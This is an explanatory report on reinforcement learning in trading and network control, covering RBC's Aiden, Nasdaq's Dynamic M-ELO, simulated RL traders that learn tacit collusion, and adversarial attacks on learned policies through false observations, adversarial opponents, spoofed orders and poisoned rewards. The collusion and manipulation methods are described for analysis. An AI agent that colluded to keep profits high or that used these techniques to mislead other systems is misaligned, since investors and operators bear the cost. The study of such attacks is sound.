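RBC launched Aiden in October 2020 for clients trading US and Canadian shares, according to Markets Media, which reported in 2021 that the bank was preparing to launch it in Europe. Its first algorithm was VWAP. A later one, Aiden Arrival, targets the arrival price and uses more than 300 inputs, according to an RBC press release carried by Finextra. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* describes plans to extend the technology to currencies and interest-rate products. RBC's website still presents Aiden as a current product, so it is in production for shares, but the plans alone don't show that it trades anything else. It is unclear how much of RBC's trading goes through Aiden or how much it saves clients.

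The press release says that Aiden Arrival uses RL "to gain experience in real-time", and RBC likewise describes Aiden as learning and adapting in real time. The technical article, however, describes training in a simulator. The difference matters for security because, if the policy learns online, other traders can influence its future behaviour as well as its present decisions. But the promotional wording may mean only that a fixed policy responds to current conditions, as any policy does.

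There is less evidence about other banks and trading firms. *Using AI to Trade?* (Chen, 2020) summarises a JPMorgan paper on execution with a simulated market response, which is evidence of research but not of live use. In September 2026, Hudson River Trading (2026) described an intern's project that trained an RL agent to trade towards a target position using predictions of price changes. Whether RL is useful for trading was an open question in the project. This suggests that RL is not yet routine for this task even at a technically advanced firm, although trading firms have good reasons to keep their best methods secret.

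### Nasdaq's adjustable waiting time

Regulation has made Nasdaq's system much easier to examine. The system applies to the midpoint extended life order, or M-ELO, which is meant for large investors who care more about a fair price than speed. The order is hidden, must wait through a holding period before it can trade, and trades at the midpoint between the best bid and ask across the US market.

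The wait protects investors from faster traders. Suppose a share's midpoint is $50.00 and is about to rise to $50.05. A trader who sees this coming a few milliseconds early would like to buy at $50.00 from a slower investor. If both orders must wait, the price will probably have moved before they can trade. But a wait that is longer than necessary means fewer trades, because the investor's broker may send the order elsewhere.

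Nasdaq set the holding period at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. It then developed Dynamic M-ELO, in which an RL policy adjusts the period for each stock separately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to approve the change, and its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) gives an unusually detailed public account of a commercial RL system.

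Every 30 seconds, the policy receives 142 measurements and can lengthen or shorten the period by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds, or leave it unchanged. The period starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds and must normally stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds. The policy tends to lengthen it when the gap between bid and ask is wider or prices are more variable, and tends to shorten it when trades are larger.

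A separate fixed rule deals with sudden instability. Whenever the best bid or ask changes, the system compares the highest and lowest midpoints of the last three seconds. If the gap exceeds a threshold set for that share, the holding period rises to 12 milliseconds for at least three-quarters of a second, whatever the RL policy has chosen. The threshold is set at the level that the gap exceeded for about 1% of the previous trading day. For example, if the threshold is three cents, a midpoint that has ranged from $10.00 to $10.05 triggers the rule.

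### How Nasdaq trained it

*Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes* (Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) explains the reward and the training. The fill rate is the share of incoming orders, by number of shares, that trade. The markout is how far the midpoint moves, in either direction, in the second after a trade. If a trade happens at $50.00 and the midpoint is $50.01 a second later, the markout is two basis points. A small markout means neither side traded just before the price moved much against it.

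The reward compares the policy with the old 10-millisecond wait:

r = λ × (reduction in markout) + (1 − λ) × (increase in fill rate)

The weight λ sets the balance between the two aims, but Kafkes and colleagues do not give its value. Their printed formula reverses the markout term, which would reward larger price movements, but their stated aim is clearly to reduce them.

They trained a double deep Q-network, the method that Huawei's ACC uses to tune switches, in a simulator based on orders from the first quarter of 2022. The data covered 380 of the 6,257 shares that trade with M-ELO and about 67% of M-ELO's volume. A shorter wait changes which orders are cancelled, because some orders that investors cancelled would have traded first, and others would have stayed open for investors to cancel later. The simulator therefore draws new cancellations at random, based on how often and how quickly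 each user had cancelled orders in that share at that time of day.

The simulator closely reproduced the real trades when the wait was set to 10 milliseconds, though it produced slightly too few. This is a sensible check, but the policy normally chooses waits between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds, and there were no real trades at those settings to compare with. In the simulator, fill rates rose by 20.3% and markouts fell by 11.4%. Nasdaq also advertised a combined improvement of 31.7%, which is just the sum of the two percentages.

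Nasdaq retrains the policy every week outside trading hours, starting from the existing version, and uses the new version only if it expects better results. Nasdaq must seek the SEC's approval to change the inputs, the permitted range or the size of the steps, but not to change how much weight the policy gives each input. If it expects the fill rate or markout to change by 10% or more, it alerts traders first.

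One commenter objected that retraining might change how long the same order waits in the same market conditions, so Nasdaq would be exercising a broker's discretion. The SEC disagreed because the method is fixed before each trading day begins. It accepted that anyone, including Nasdaq, would find it "immensely difficult" to predict an exact holding period, but considered the published limits sufficient.

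### What happened in live use

Nasdaq finished introducing the new order type in the second quarter of 2024. That July, its chief executive, Adena Friedman, said volumes and fill rates had each risen by 20% (Basar, 2024, *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*).

Nasdaq's monthly figures, by contrast, show that fill rates fell in all seven order-size categories between March 2024, the last full month of the fixed wait, and May, when the rollout finished. The rate fell from 86.0% to 80.0% for orders of up to 100 shares, and from 41.3% to 36.5% for orders between 1,001 and 2,000 shares. Markouts also got worse in most categories.

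Both sets of figures could be accurate. Friedman may have used different months, and an overall rate can rise while the rate in every category falls if traders send more of the small orders that usually get filled. Comparing two months also doesn't show what caused the change. Switching between algorithms, as Lyft did, or running the old and new waits at the same time on randomly chosen shares would show this more reliably. The public evidence does not confirm that the simulated improvement carries over to live trading.

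### How learning traders could keep profits high

Aiden and Dynamic M-ELO both carry out decisions that an investor has already made. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) instead simulates RL systems that use private information to decide how much to trade for their own profit. The simulations test whether such systems would learn to compete.

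A simplified example shows what is at stake. Two traders know that a share priced at $10.00 will be worth $10.24 at the end of the round. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price by one cent, and both pay the resulting price:

| Shares bought by A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 8,000 | $10.16 | $640 | $640 |
| 6,000 and 6,000 | $10.12 | $720 | $720 |
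| 9,000 and 6,000 | $10.15 | $810 | $540 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, or Nash equilibrium, because neither trader can earn more by changing only its own order. If both buy only 6,000 shares, each earns $80 more. But either could then earn another $90 by buying 9,000 while the other still buys 6,000, so in a single round they would not be expected to hold back.

Over many rounds, retaliation can sustain mutual restraint. If B responds to A's large order by going back to 8,000 shares for a few rounds, A's best response is to do the same, and A then earns $80 less per round than under mutual restraint. Two such rounds outweigh the $90 gain from the large order, provided that A does not discount later profits too heavily.

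Dou and colleagues use a richer model, based on one the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Besides the informed traders, it has noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore news and respond only to whether the price looks high or low relative to the asset's long-run value. A market maker, who fills the remaining orders, sets the price by weighing pricing errors against the cost of holding unwanted shares.

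Each informed trader is a separate Q-learning program, one of the simplest forms of RL. It keeps a table with an estimated long-run profit for every combination of situation and order size. A situation consists of the previous round's price and the asset's true value in the previous and current rounds. After each round the program updates one entry in the table, and it explores less as training goes on. It cannot communicate with the other programs and is given no information that they exist.

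The simulated traders nonetheless earned profits above the competitive level in a wide range of market conditions, because they traded less aggressively on what they knew. Dou and colleagues found two reasons for this.

### Retaliation that nobody programmed

In some markets, the programs learned to retaliate. They cannot see one another's orders, but when the price moves unusually far for a given change in value, it is a sign that someone has traded heavily. In the example, A's larger order takes the price to $10.15 instead of $10.12. That three-cent difference stands out if noise traders usually move the price by less than a cent, but not if they often move it by ten cents.

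The programs reach this pattern in stages. Early in training, they all trade at random and aggressive orders earn the most, so they all become aggressive, which drives down the profits of aggressive trading. Through occasional exploration, they then learn that holding back earns more after a round with a moderate price movement. Once they all do this, price movements stay moderate and they continue to hold back. After a large price movement, aggressive trading still has the highest estimated value, so they all return to it for a while, which works as a punishment although the programs have no concept of punishment.

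The mechanism works only if prices reveal how much the informed traders bought or sold. Noise trading must therefore be low, and investors who ignore news must make up a large part of the market. When there are few such investors, informed traders have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid giving away what they know, and the price is then a poor indication of whether one of them has stopped cooperating.

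### A shared learning bias

In other markets, the programs could not detect heavy trading and did not learn to retaliate. They still earned more than the competitive profit because of a flaw in how they learned.

Suppose an aggressive order earns 10 on average, with wide swings, while a cautious order reliably earns 9. The program starts with correct estimates and a step size of 0.1. If noise traders push the price the wrong way and the aggressive order loses 20, its estimate falls from 10 to 7. The program then switches to the cautious order and tries the aggressive one only when it explores, so it rarely corrects the mistake. If the aggressive order instead earns 40, its estimate rises to 13, but the program keeps using it and later results bring the estimate back towards 10.

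Only unlucky results therefore have a lasting effect. Aggressive orders have the most variable profits, so the programs are most likely to abandon them. A single program with this bias would earn less than it could, but when all the traders share it, they all trade less aggressively and together earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the first mechanism.

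In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues report that less noise trading strengthens collusion based on retaliation but weakens collusion based on the learning bias. A regulator who made prices more informative might therefore reduce one kind of collusion and worsen the other. A larger step size, which makes a program forget old results faster, increases profits from the bias. Collusion based on retaliation mainly hurts investors who ignore news, while collusion based on the bias mainly hurts noise traders.

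### Is it collusion?

Fortune (2025) described the simulated traders as forming price-fixing cartels. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" itself. He points out that to collude is to have a secret agreement, yet the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent".

This is largely right as a point about language and law. Dou and colleagues say that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, and that their simulated traders would fall outside it. They define collusion by its results, with traders earning more than the competitive profit by holding back, although each could gain in the short term by competing harder. Economists have long used "collusion" for retaliation without an agreement. The word fits the learning bias less well, because there nothing deters a trader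 from competing harder, and the trader has only failed to learn that doing so would be profitable.

The objection doesn't undermine the simulation results. An investor who gets a worse price loses the same amount whether the cause is a conspiracy, tacit retaliation or poor learning. The cause matters more for the remedy, because nobody can be prosecuted for choosing a step size badly.

The more serious doubt is whether real trading systems would behave like this. Dou and colleagues call their study qualitative and a proof of concept. They gave all their simulated traders the same algorithm and settings, which they say helps produce both kinds of collusion but is not strictly necessary. Each program uses a small table and a few inputs, while Aiden uses a neural network and several hundred inputs. The programs also learn over many rounds of an unchanging game. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic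 Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a discussant's presentation on the paper, Yang (2025) stresses that the question is how the algorithms behave once their learning has stabilised. Real markets may change before that happens.

Competition between firms might also remove the learning bias. A firm with a better algorithm would discover that aggressive trading is profitable and take profits from its rivals. Dou and colleagues reply that the rivals would then upgrade too, leaving almost no profit for anyone, so all of them would settle for similar basic algorithms. This is the weakest step in their argument. It explains why firms as a group would prefer simple algorithms, but each firm still gains by upgrading first, just as trader A gains by buying 9,000 shares. Unless firms can punish an upgrade, they would find it at least as hard to keep using simple algorithms as to keep trading cautiously.

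Separate research on market makers, which quote prices to other traders, reached a similar result. HEC Paris reports that learning algorithms in this role learned to protect themselves from better-informed customers, but stopped undercutting one another too soon and kept charging more than the competitive price. They might have needed billions of trades to learn to compete properly, which supports the idea that incomplete learning alone can keep prices high. The research also found that reducing the tick size, the smallest permitted difference between prices, does not always make such algorithms compete more, although regulators usually expect it to.

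Evidence from real markets is still missing. Dou and colleagues cite a remark by Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that machines in high-frequency trading already showed cooperative behaviour without human input. But in November 2023 Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* reported that there was no evidence of AI collusion in financial markets, and the later work described here consists of simulations. High profits in a real market would not be enough to establish collusion, because outsiders rarely know what information each trader had or which algorithm it used.

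### Orders as observations, rewards and training data

No source here reports an attack on Aiden or Dynamic M-ELO, so what follows is inferred from their designs.

Anyone who can place an order can change Aiden's observations. Its market features include the balance between waiting buyers and sellers, which a single large limit order can shift. Placing such orders intending to cancel them is called spoofing and is illegal in the United States, but legitimate orders have the same effect on the observation. Although outsiders affect how quickly Aiden's orders trade, they cannot edit the features that describe its behaviour.

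The VWAP in Aiden's reward also depends on other people's trades, so a trader could in principle move the benchmark by trading at unfavourable prices. If Aiden trains only in a simulator, this could affect it only through the past data that RBC feeds in, where one trader's activity would be a tiny part of the total except in rarely traded stocks. If Aiden learns from live trades, the effect would be quicker and more direct.

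Nasdaq told the SEC that Dynamic M-ELO would be hard to manipulate because it relies on market-wide conditions, not on what participants do with M-ELOs in a given share. This is partly contradicted by Nasdaq's own list of the policy's inputs, which includes the number of participants placing M-ELO sell orders and the number of bids left waiting in the M-ELO book. In a rarely traded share, a handful of traders could change both. Having 142 inputs doesn't prove that the policy is hard to influence either, because a neural network can depend heavily on a few of them.

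The fixed limits are a better defence. Moving the holding period from one end of its normal range to the other takes at least five changes, 30 seconds apart, and gains the manipulator 2.25 milliseconds. M-ELO trades also made up only about 0.12% of US share trading by value in July 2023. The SEC's conclusion that manipulation would probably cost more than it earned therefore seems reasonable. The instability rule is simpler to trigger because it depends only on the midpoint, but triggering it only makes everyone wait 12 milliseconds.

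Participants can also influence the system more slowly, through weekly retraining. Their orders from one week become training data for the next, and if Nasdaq still simulates cancellations as it did in 2022, each user's past cancellations also shape the simulated market. Nasdaq checks that a new version performs better, but participants may also have shaped the data used for that check. Uber's accuracy check has the same weakness.

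The influence is greatest in the simulations by Dou and colleagues, because the traders' orders help determine one another's observations, profits and training data. None of these traders is trying to mislead the others, but a real trader who knew that a rival learned in this way might try. It could, for instance, trade heavily whenever the rival did, so that the rival's aggressive orders lost money. The bias towards unlucky results would then help the attacker, since a few losing rounds might deter the rival from trading aggressively long after the attacker had stopped.

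## What happens when someone distorts what the system observes?

An outsider can mislead a trained policy by changing what it observes, without touching its code, rewards or training data. Researchers have done this in the laboratory by falsifying measurements and by acting in ways that the policy observes correctly but handles badly. For example, a Go program far stronger than any human lost to an opponent that amateurs could beat. Hand-written rules also depend on their inputs, and in a 2026 comparison of network controllers, the learned ones generally lost less performance than the hand-written ones.

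### A false reading of a true state

Let π(a | s) be the probability that a policy picks action a in state s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, add an adversary who replaces s with a false reading ν(s). The policy then picks actions with probability:

π(a | ν(s)), where ν(s) belongs to B(s)

B(s) is the set of false readings that the adversary may substitute for the real state s. Without this limit, the adversary could make the observation meaningless. A false reading doesn't change the state itself. Suppose the air in a data-centre aisle is at 27°C and the adversary may shift the reading by up to 3°C. A reading of 24°C may lead the policy to slow the fans, and the aisle then warms up from 27°C.

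The value of a policy under the most damaging adversary is:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from the true state s to s′. The adversary picks the false reading ŝ with the lowest total, counting both the next reward and later ones. It may therefore do less damage at first to steer the system into a state where more damage is possible.

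Distorted observations change which policies are good. In a three-state example, the policy that was best without an adversary earned nothing when an adversary mixed up its readings. A policy that acted at random still earned something, because it ignored the readings. Zhang and colleagues also proved that there may be no policy that is best from every state when an adversary distorts the readings, although there always is one without the adversary.

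### Why errors build up

The same work puts a ceiling on the damage:

largest loss of value ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × Rₘₐₓ × D

Rₘₐₓ is the size of the largest possible reward, and D is the most that a permitted false reading can change the policy's action probabilities. If the policy chooses between two actions, and the worst false reading moves the probability of one from 70% to 75%, D is 0.05.

The multiplier grows quickly with the horizon. It is 2 when γ is 0, 182 when γ is 0.9, and 19,802 when γ is 0.99. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a false reading can shift the probabilities by only one percentage point. With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 1.82 out of a possible total of 10. With γ at 0.99, the bound is 198, which guarantees nothing because the possible total is only 100. Actual losses may be far smaller, but a small error in each decision does not prove that the total loss over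 a long task will be small.

Errors build up fastest when each action starts from the previous one. Suppose false readings make a controller choose a rate 5% too low at every step. If it calculates each rate afresh, the rate stays 5% too low. If it multiplies the previous rate, as NVIDIA's RL-CC does, the rate falls to 36% of the right level after 20 steps, unless a later measurement reveals the unused capacity. When a policy uses a history of observations, one false reading also remains among its inputs for several decisions.

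In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) found such a failure in Orca, an RL congestion controller. Orca works on top of a hand-written rule called Cubic, which calculates a congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in flight. Orca's policy outputs a number *a* between −1 and 1 and multiplies Cubic's window by 2²ᵃ, so it can cut the window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold.

The researchers added random errors of up to 5% to the queueing delay that Orca observes. Orca had been using most of the available capacity on one test trace, but with the errors it kept its window small even when the observed delay was low, and left much of the link idle. On another trace, Orca failed without added errors. Cubic raised the window above 100, and Orca repeatedly cut it to below 50.

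Yang and colleagues also used a formal verifier, software that calculates the range of outputs a policy could give for a range of inputs. They used it to check whether a 5% error in the delay could change Orca's window by more than 1%. The verifier could rule this out at fewer than 5% of steps for Orca, and at 44% to 70% of steps for C3, a version of Orca trained with feedback from the verifier. These figures may understate Orca's robustness, since 1% is a strict limit and the verifier overestimates the range of outputs.

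### Changing the measurement or changing the world

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that altering an observation can do harm only if it changes the policy's decision. Altering the environment can do harm even if the policy acts exactly as before. For example, a forged delay reading has no effect on a policy that ignores delay, but a real queue holds up packets whatever the policy does.

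Early research mostly concerned altered observations. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports that small changes to the screen image misled policies trained with each of three RL methods on four Atari games. Changes designed against one policy also interfered with others trained for the same game, so an attacker might not need access to the exact policy. But the attacker would still have to alter the policy's input directly, and Gleave (2020) argues in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that attackers can rarely do so. For example, other drivers can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels.

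Congestion control shows how both routes can lead to the same mistake. Some controllers decide how much data to keep in flight by multiplying the link's speed by the shortest round-trip time they have measured, which should be the time on an empty network. At 100 megabits per second and 20 milliseconds, this gives:

100,000,000 × 0.020 / 8 = 250,000 bytes, or 250 kB

If the sender takes the minimum to be 30 milliseconds, it keeps 375 kB in flight. The link cannot carry data any faster, so the extra 125 kB waits in a queue and adds 10 milliseconds to the round trip. The true round trip is now 30 milliseconds, the same as the false minimum, so the sender has no sign that it has created a queue. If the sender instead takes the minimum to be 10 milliseconds, it keeps only 125 kB in flight and uses half the link's capacity.

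A hand-written rule that uses this formula makes this mistake. Google's BBR, for example, estimates the link's speed and minimum round-trip time and bases its sending rate on them. A learned policy's response would depend on its training.

An attacker would have to interfere with the sender's measurements to falsify the minimum round-trip time directly, but other users could produce the same reading just by sending traffic. If they kept a 10-millisecond queue on the link for as long as the sender was measuring, the sender's measurements would be accurate, but the shortest round trip it could record would be 30 milliseconds.

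### Adversarial policies

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed how much a participant can achieve without altering any data. In its two-player games between simulated robots, each policy observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had already trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent for winning. They could run as many games against the victim as they liked, but did not use the internals of its network.

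In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact.

Strange behaviour alone did not explain the adversarial blocker's wins, since blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games. Gleave and colleagues then gave the runner a fixed, typical position in place of the blocker's real one. This "masked" runner did worse than the unmasked one against the normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but it won 99% against the adversarial blocker. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed.

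The method did not work everywhere. In a sumo game, where a player loses by falling, the adversary learned to kneel. Kneeling beat one victim in most games but did worse than normal opponents against two others. The method also did poorly against four-legged robots, whose policies receive 15 numbers about the opponent's joints instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues suggest that policies are easier to mislead when an attacker controls more of their inputs. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the robots' bodies differ too.

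Even a very strong policy can be misled. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with an adversary that played against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mainly by luring it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo without becoming good at Go.

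Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues needed to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice, but not to read its weights. The strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained adversaries beat all three.

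Later researchers extended adversarial policies to games in which one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss, and to teams of cooperating policies. With teams it is harder to tell why an attack worked. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* criticises an earlier attack in which the attacker controlled one member of the team. Making one member act at random could greatly increase the team's failures, so a failure does not show that the attacker misled the others. A test like the masked runner would help to distinguish misleading the others from the effect of losing one member's help.

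### How CCLab attacks congestion controllers

Unlike these games, *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing congestion controllers, compares learned policies with the conventional software they might replace. Its adversary is itself an RL policy. At regular intervals, it observes the state of the network and chooses a disturbance, and its reward rises as the controller uses less of the link's capacity.

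The adversary's first reward was simply the negative of the reward that Orca trains on, and the results were hard to interpret. The learned controllers mostly suffered longer queues, while the hand-written ones used less capacity but also had shorter queues. Since a sender can always shorten its queue by sending less, it was unclear which had suffered more. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the reward to:

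r = −(share of capacity used) − (a penalty if queueing delay is below its normal level)

The adversary now had to make the controller waste capacity without letting the queue become shorter than usual.

In CCLab's input tests, the adversary alters the minimum round-trip time by up to 5% or up to 50% before the controller uses it. In the environment tests, the adversary changes the link's capacity instead. Both sets of tests used real implementations of the controllers, running on a network emulator.

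The input tests covered four controllers that rely on the minimum round-trip time. Orca and Canopy (the later name for the C3 approach) are learned, while BBR and TCP Vegas are hand-written. The adversaries trained on four artificial traces of changing capacity, and Chen and colleagues tested them on 14 other traces. The table shows the average share of capacity that each controller used.

| Controller | Type | No distortion | Up to 5% | Up to 50% |
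|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Learned | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% |
| Canopy | Learned | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| BBR | Hand-written | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% |
| TCP Vegas | Hand-written | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% |

With the larger distortion, both hand-written rules lost more than both learned controllers. The same was true on traces from real mobile networks.

Orca's small loss at 5% distortion in CCLab is an average, whereas Yang and colleagues picked out a trace on which Orca failed. They also distorted a different input, the queueing delay, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Even in CCLab's test, the 5% distortion raised Orca's 95th-percentile queueing delay from 12.5 to 19 milliseconds, which the average doesn't show.

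### What happened when the link itself changed

In the environment tests, the adversary could set the link's capacity anywhere from 1 to 96 megabits per second. At first it jumped between the extremes, which would defeat any controller, so Chen and colleagues limited the average change between steps to 48 megabits per second. This is still a harsh test, since the limit is half the maximum capacity.

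They trained one adversary against each of six controllers, kept the trace on which that controller did worst, and replayed it on the other five. For comparison, they generated ten random traces under the same limits. The last column gives the drop, in percentage points, from the random traces to the worst of the six adversarial ones.

| Controller | Type | Random traces | Trace built against it | Worst of six traces | Largest loss |
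|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Learned | 95.6% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 12 |
| Canopy | Learned | 89.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 7 |
| Cubic | Hand-written | 94.5% | 86.8% | 75.7% | 19 |
| TCP Vegas | Hand-written | 65.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 17 |
| TCP Illinois | Hand-written | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 18 |
| TCP LP | Hand-written | 85.6% | 75.4% | 56.0% | 30 |

By this measure, the learned controllers were the most robust. The result is less clear if each controller is tested only on the trace built against it, because Cubic then loses eight points and Orca loses ten. Cubic's 19-point loss came on the trace built against TCP Vegas, and TCP LP's 30-point loss came on the trace built against Canopy.

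The adversaries therefore often missed the worst conditions for their own targets. They may have missed worse conditions for Orca and Canopy too, so the losses in the table are minimums. Chen and colleagues add that queues were often shorter on the borrowed traces, which probably explains part of the extra loss.

On the trace built against Cubic, Cubic's hand-written rule still did better than Orca on both capacity and delay. Cubic used 86.8% of the capacity with an average queueing delay of 44 milliseconds, while Orca used 85.5% with a delay of 72 milliseconds. The extra delay hardly matters for a large download, but it would for a video call.

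### Why the learned controllers held up

Contrary to what Chen and colleagues first suspected, the learned controllers adjusted their windows less smoothly than the hand-written rules. On the trace built against Canopy, the windows of Orca and Canopy changed several times as much from step to step as those of the hand-written rules. The difference seems to lie in timing. Orca's window followed changes in capacity closely, while Cubic's followed them only loosely.

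TCP LP shows how a fixed rule can fail. It was designed for background transfers that should give way to other traffic, so it backs off as soon as rising delay suggests congestion. The adversary made the capacity rise and fall in repeated bursts, each of which left a little more data in the queue, until the delay crossed TCP LP's threshold. TCP LP then cut its window sharply just before capacity rose again, and rebuilt it too slowly to use the next burst. Orca used about 93% of the capacity on the same trace. TCP LP's 30-point loss is partly a result of backing off early, as its designers intended.

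Faster reactions could plausibly explain the learned controllers' advantage, but the only evidence comes from comparing how the controllers behaved on particular traces. Nobody has yet slowed down a learned controller, while keeping everything else the same, to check whether it loses that advantage.

The finding also covers few systems. Orca and Canopy are closely related and both adjust Cubic's window, so the tests provide little evidence about the Teams estimator or RL-CC. All the tests ran on an emulator, and the environment tests did not include BBR, which did worst in the input tests.

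The tests also don't show what a real attacker could do. Chen and colleagues say that the input tests aren't meant to model one, because an attacker would have to compromise the measurement software. They present the changes in capacity as difficult network conditions that could arise naturally. Someone who could set a link's capacity at every step could also cut it off, whereas a neighbour who can only add traffic has much less control.

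Hand-written rules also have hidden weaknesses. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 Linux congestion-control rules two at a time, using an automated search for conditions in which one did worse than the other. The search succeeded in 448 of 544 cases. In one comparison, the first version of BBR achieved more than five times the throughput of the third. The researchers traced some failures to bugs in Linux, including one that made a sender stop until a timer ran out. Engineers can correct a bug like that once they find it, but a neural network has no faulty line of code to correct, which is a disadvantage even if it fails less often.

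### Orders that mislead

Traders distorted one another's observations long before they used RL. Spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, gives a false impression of supply or demand. Suppose a program judges where the price is heading from the balance of waiting orders:

(shares bid for − shares offered) / (shares bid for + shares offered)

With 500 shares on each side, the balance is 0. If a spoofer adds bids for 1,500 shares, the balance becomes 0.6, which suggests that the price will rise. If the program buys in response, the spoofer can sell at a better price and withdraw the bids.

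The market data are accurate, because the orders are in the book when the program reads them. As Gleave and colleagues point out, a trader can add orders to a victim's data feed but cannot change how other traders' orders appear in it. Like the robot that lay on the ground, a spoofer can influence what the victim observes only through its own actions.

In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under the 2010 US ban on spoofing. His software placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second, while its smaller orders on the other side of the market traded. The court sentenced him to three years in prison. The same trick can fool any software or person that reacts to waiting orders, and the case did not depend on whether the victims used RL.

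Researchers have also misled trading models in experiments. In 2020, Goldblum and colleagues attacked models that only predict asset values, in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, and Faghan and colleagues attacked RL policies, in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*. A wrong prediction has no effect until someone acts on it, but a misled trading policy buys or sells, and its next decision starts from a position it should not have taken.

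### What access the attackers had

The experiments gave attackers quite different powers:

| Experiment | What the attacker changed | What else the attacker had |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* | Screen images | The policy, or another one trained for the same game |
| Gleave and colleagues | Its own movements | Unlimited practice against a frozen victim |
| Wang and colleagues | Its own moves | Practice, and the victim network's output for any position |
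| Chen and colleagues, input tests | The minimum round-trip time | Practice against the running controller |
| Chen and colleagues, environment tests | The link's capacity | Practice against the running controller |

In almost every case, the attacker could practise on the victim or a copy of it. Some deployed systems would allow this. The Teams estimator runs on the receiving computer, so anyone with the app probably has a copy of the policy. Anyone who bought a network card running RL-CC would have a copy of RL-CC's policy too.

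RBC's Aiden and Nasdaq's policy run on their owners' machines, so an outsider could practise attacking them only in the live market, where every mistake costs money and regulators can inspect the orders. The alternative is to train a substitute and hope that an attack that works on it also works on the original, as happened between Atari policies and between Go programs. Nasdaq's published list of inputs would make a substitute easier to build, while RBC has described Aiden's inputs only in general terms.

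How much of the observation an attacker controls also matters. In the robot games, the opponent was the only other player. A neighbour on a home connection may have almost as much influence over a Teams call, but a single trader has little influence over a heavily traded stock.

Gleave et al. and Wang et al. also kept the policies they attacked fixed, which matches a policy whose owner updates it only occasionally. An attack that works today may stop working against a system that keeps learning in live use, such as Lyft's matching system or Huawei's ACC.

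## What happens when someone shapes the rewards?

A false reward changes what the system learns, so the damage can continue after the attacker has gone, whereas a false observation misleads a policy only while it lasts, unless the system is also learning. In the laboratory, attackers who could edit rewards took control of simple learners with very little effort. Customers, drivers and traders usually can't edit rewards and can only act in ways that produce the rewards they want, which tends to take more effort.

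### Incomplete, steered and falsified rewards

An incomplete reward leaves out something the operator cares about. A steered reward accurately records something outsiders did to influence the system. A falsified reward records something that did not happen.

Only steering and falsification involve an adversary, but omissions from the reward determine what an adversary can take unnoticed. Facebook's login reward left out account theft, so a chart of the reward could look normal while thieves used stolen accounts, and retraining would not correct for this. To make the policy send more codes, someone would have to change engagement or costs, both of which Facebook recorded.

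An audit that compares recorded rewards with what happened can expose a falsified reward but not a steered one, because the record of a steered reward is accurate.

### How many false reports change a decision

Suppose option A truly earns 0.8 on average and option B earns 0.6. If an attacker replaces a share p of A's reports, chosen at random, with zeros, A appears to earn 0.8 × (1 − p), which falls below 0.6 once p exceeds a quarter. If every report is either 0 or 1 and the attacker changes only the 1s, changing just over a fifth of A's reports is enough, because each change removes a full point.

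An attacker who can only add reports can make B look better than A by adding false zeros for A or false 1s for B. If A has 9,000 genuine reports, pushing its average below 0.6 takes more than 3,000 false zeros. Raising B's average enough takes more false 1s than B has genuine reports. If the system has rarely tried B and has only 100 reports on it, 101 false ones are enough.

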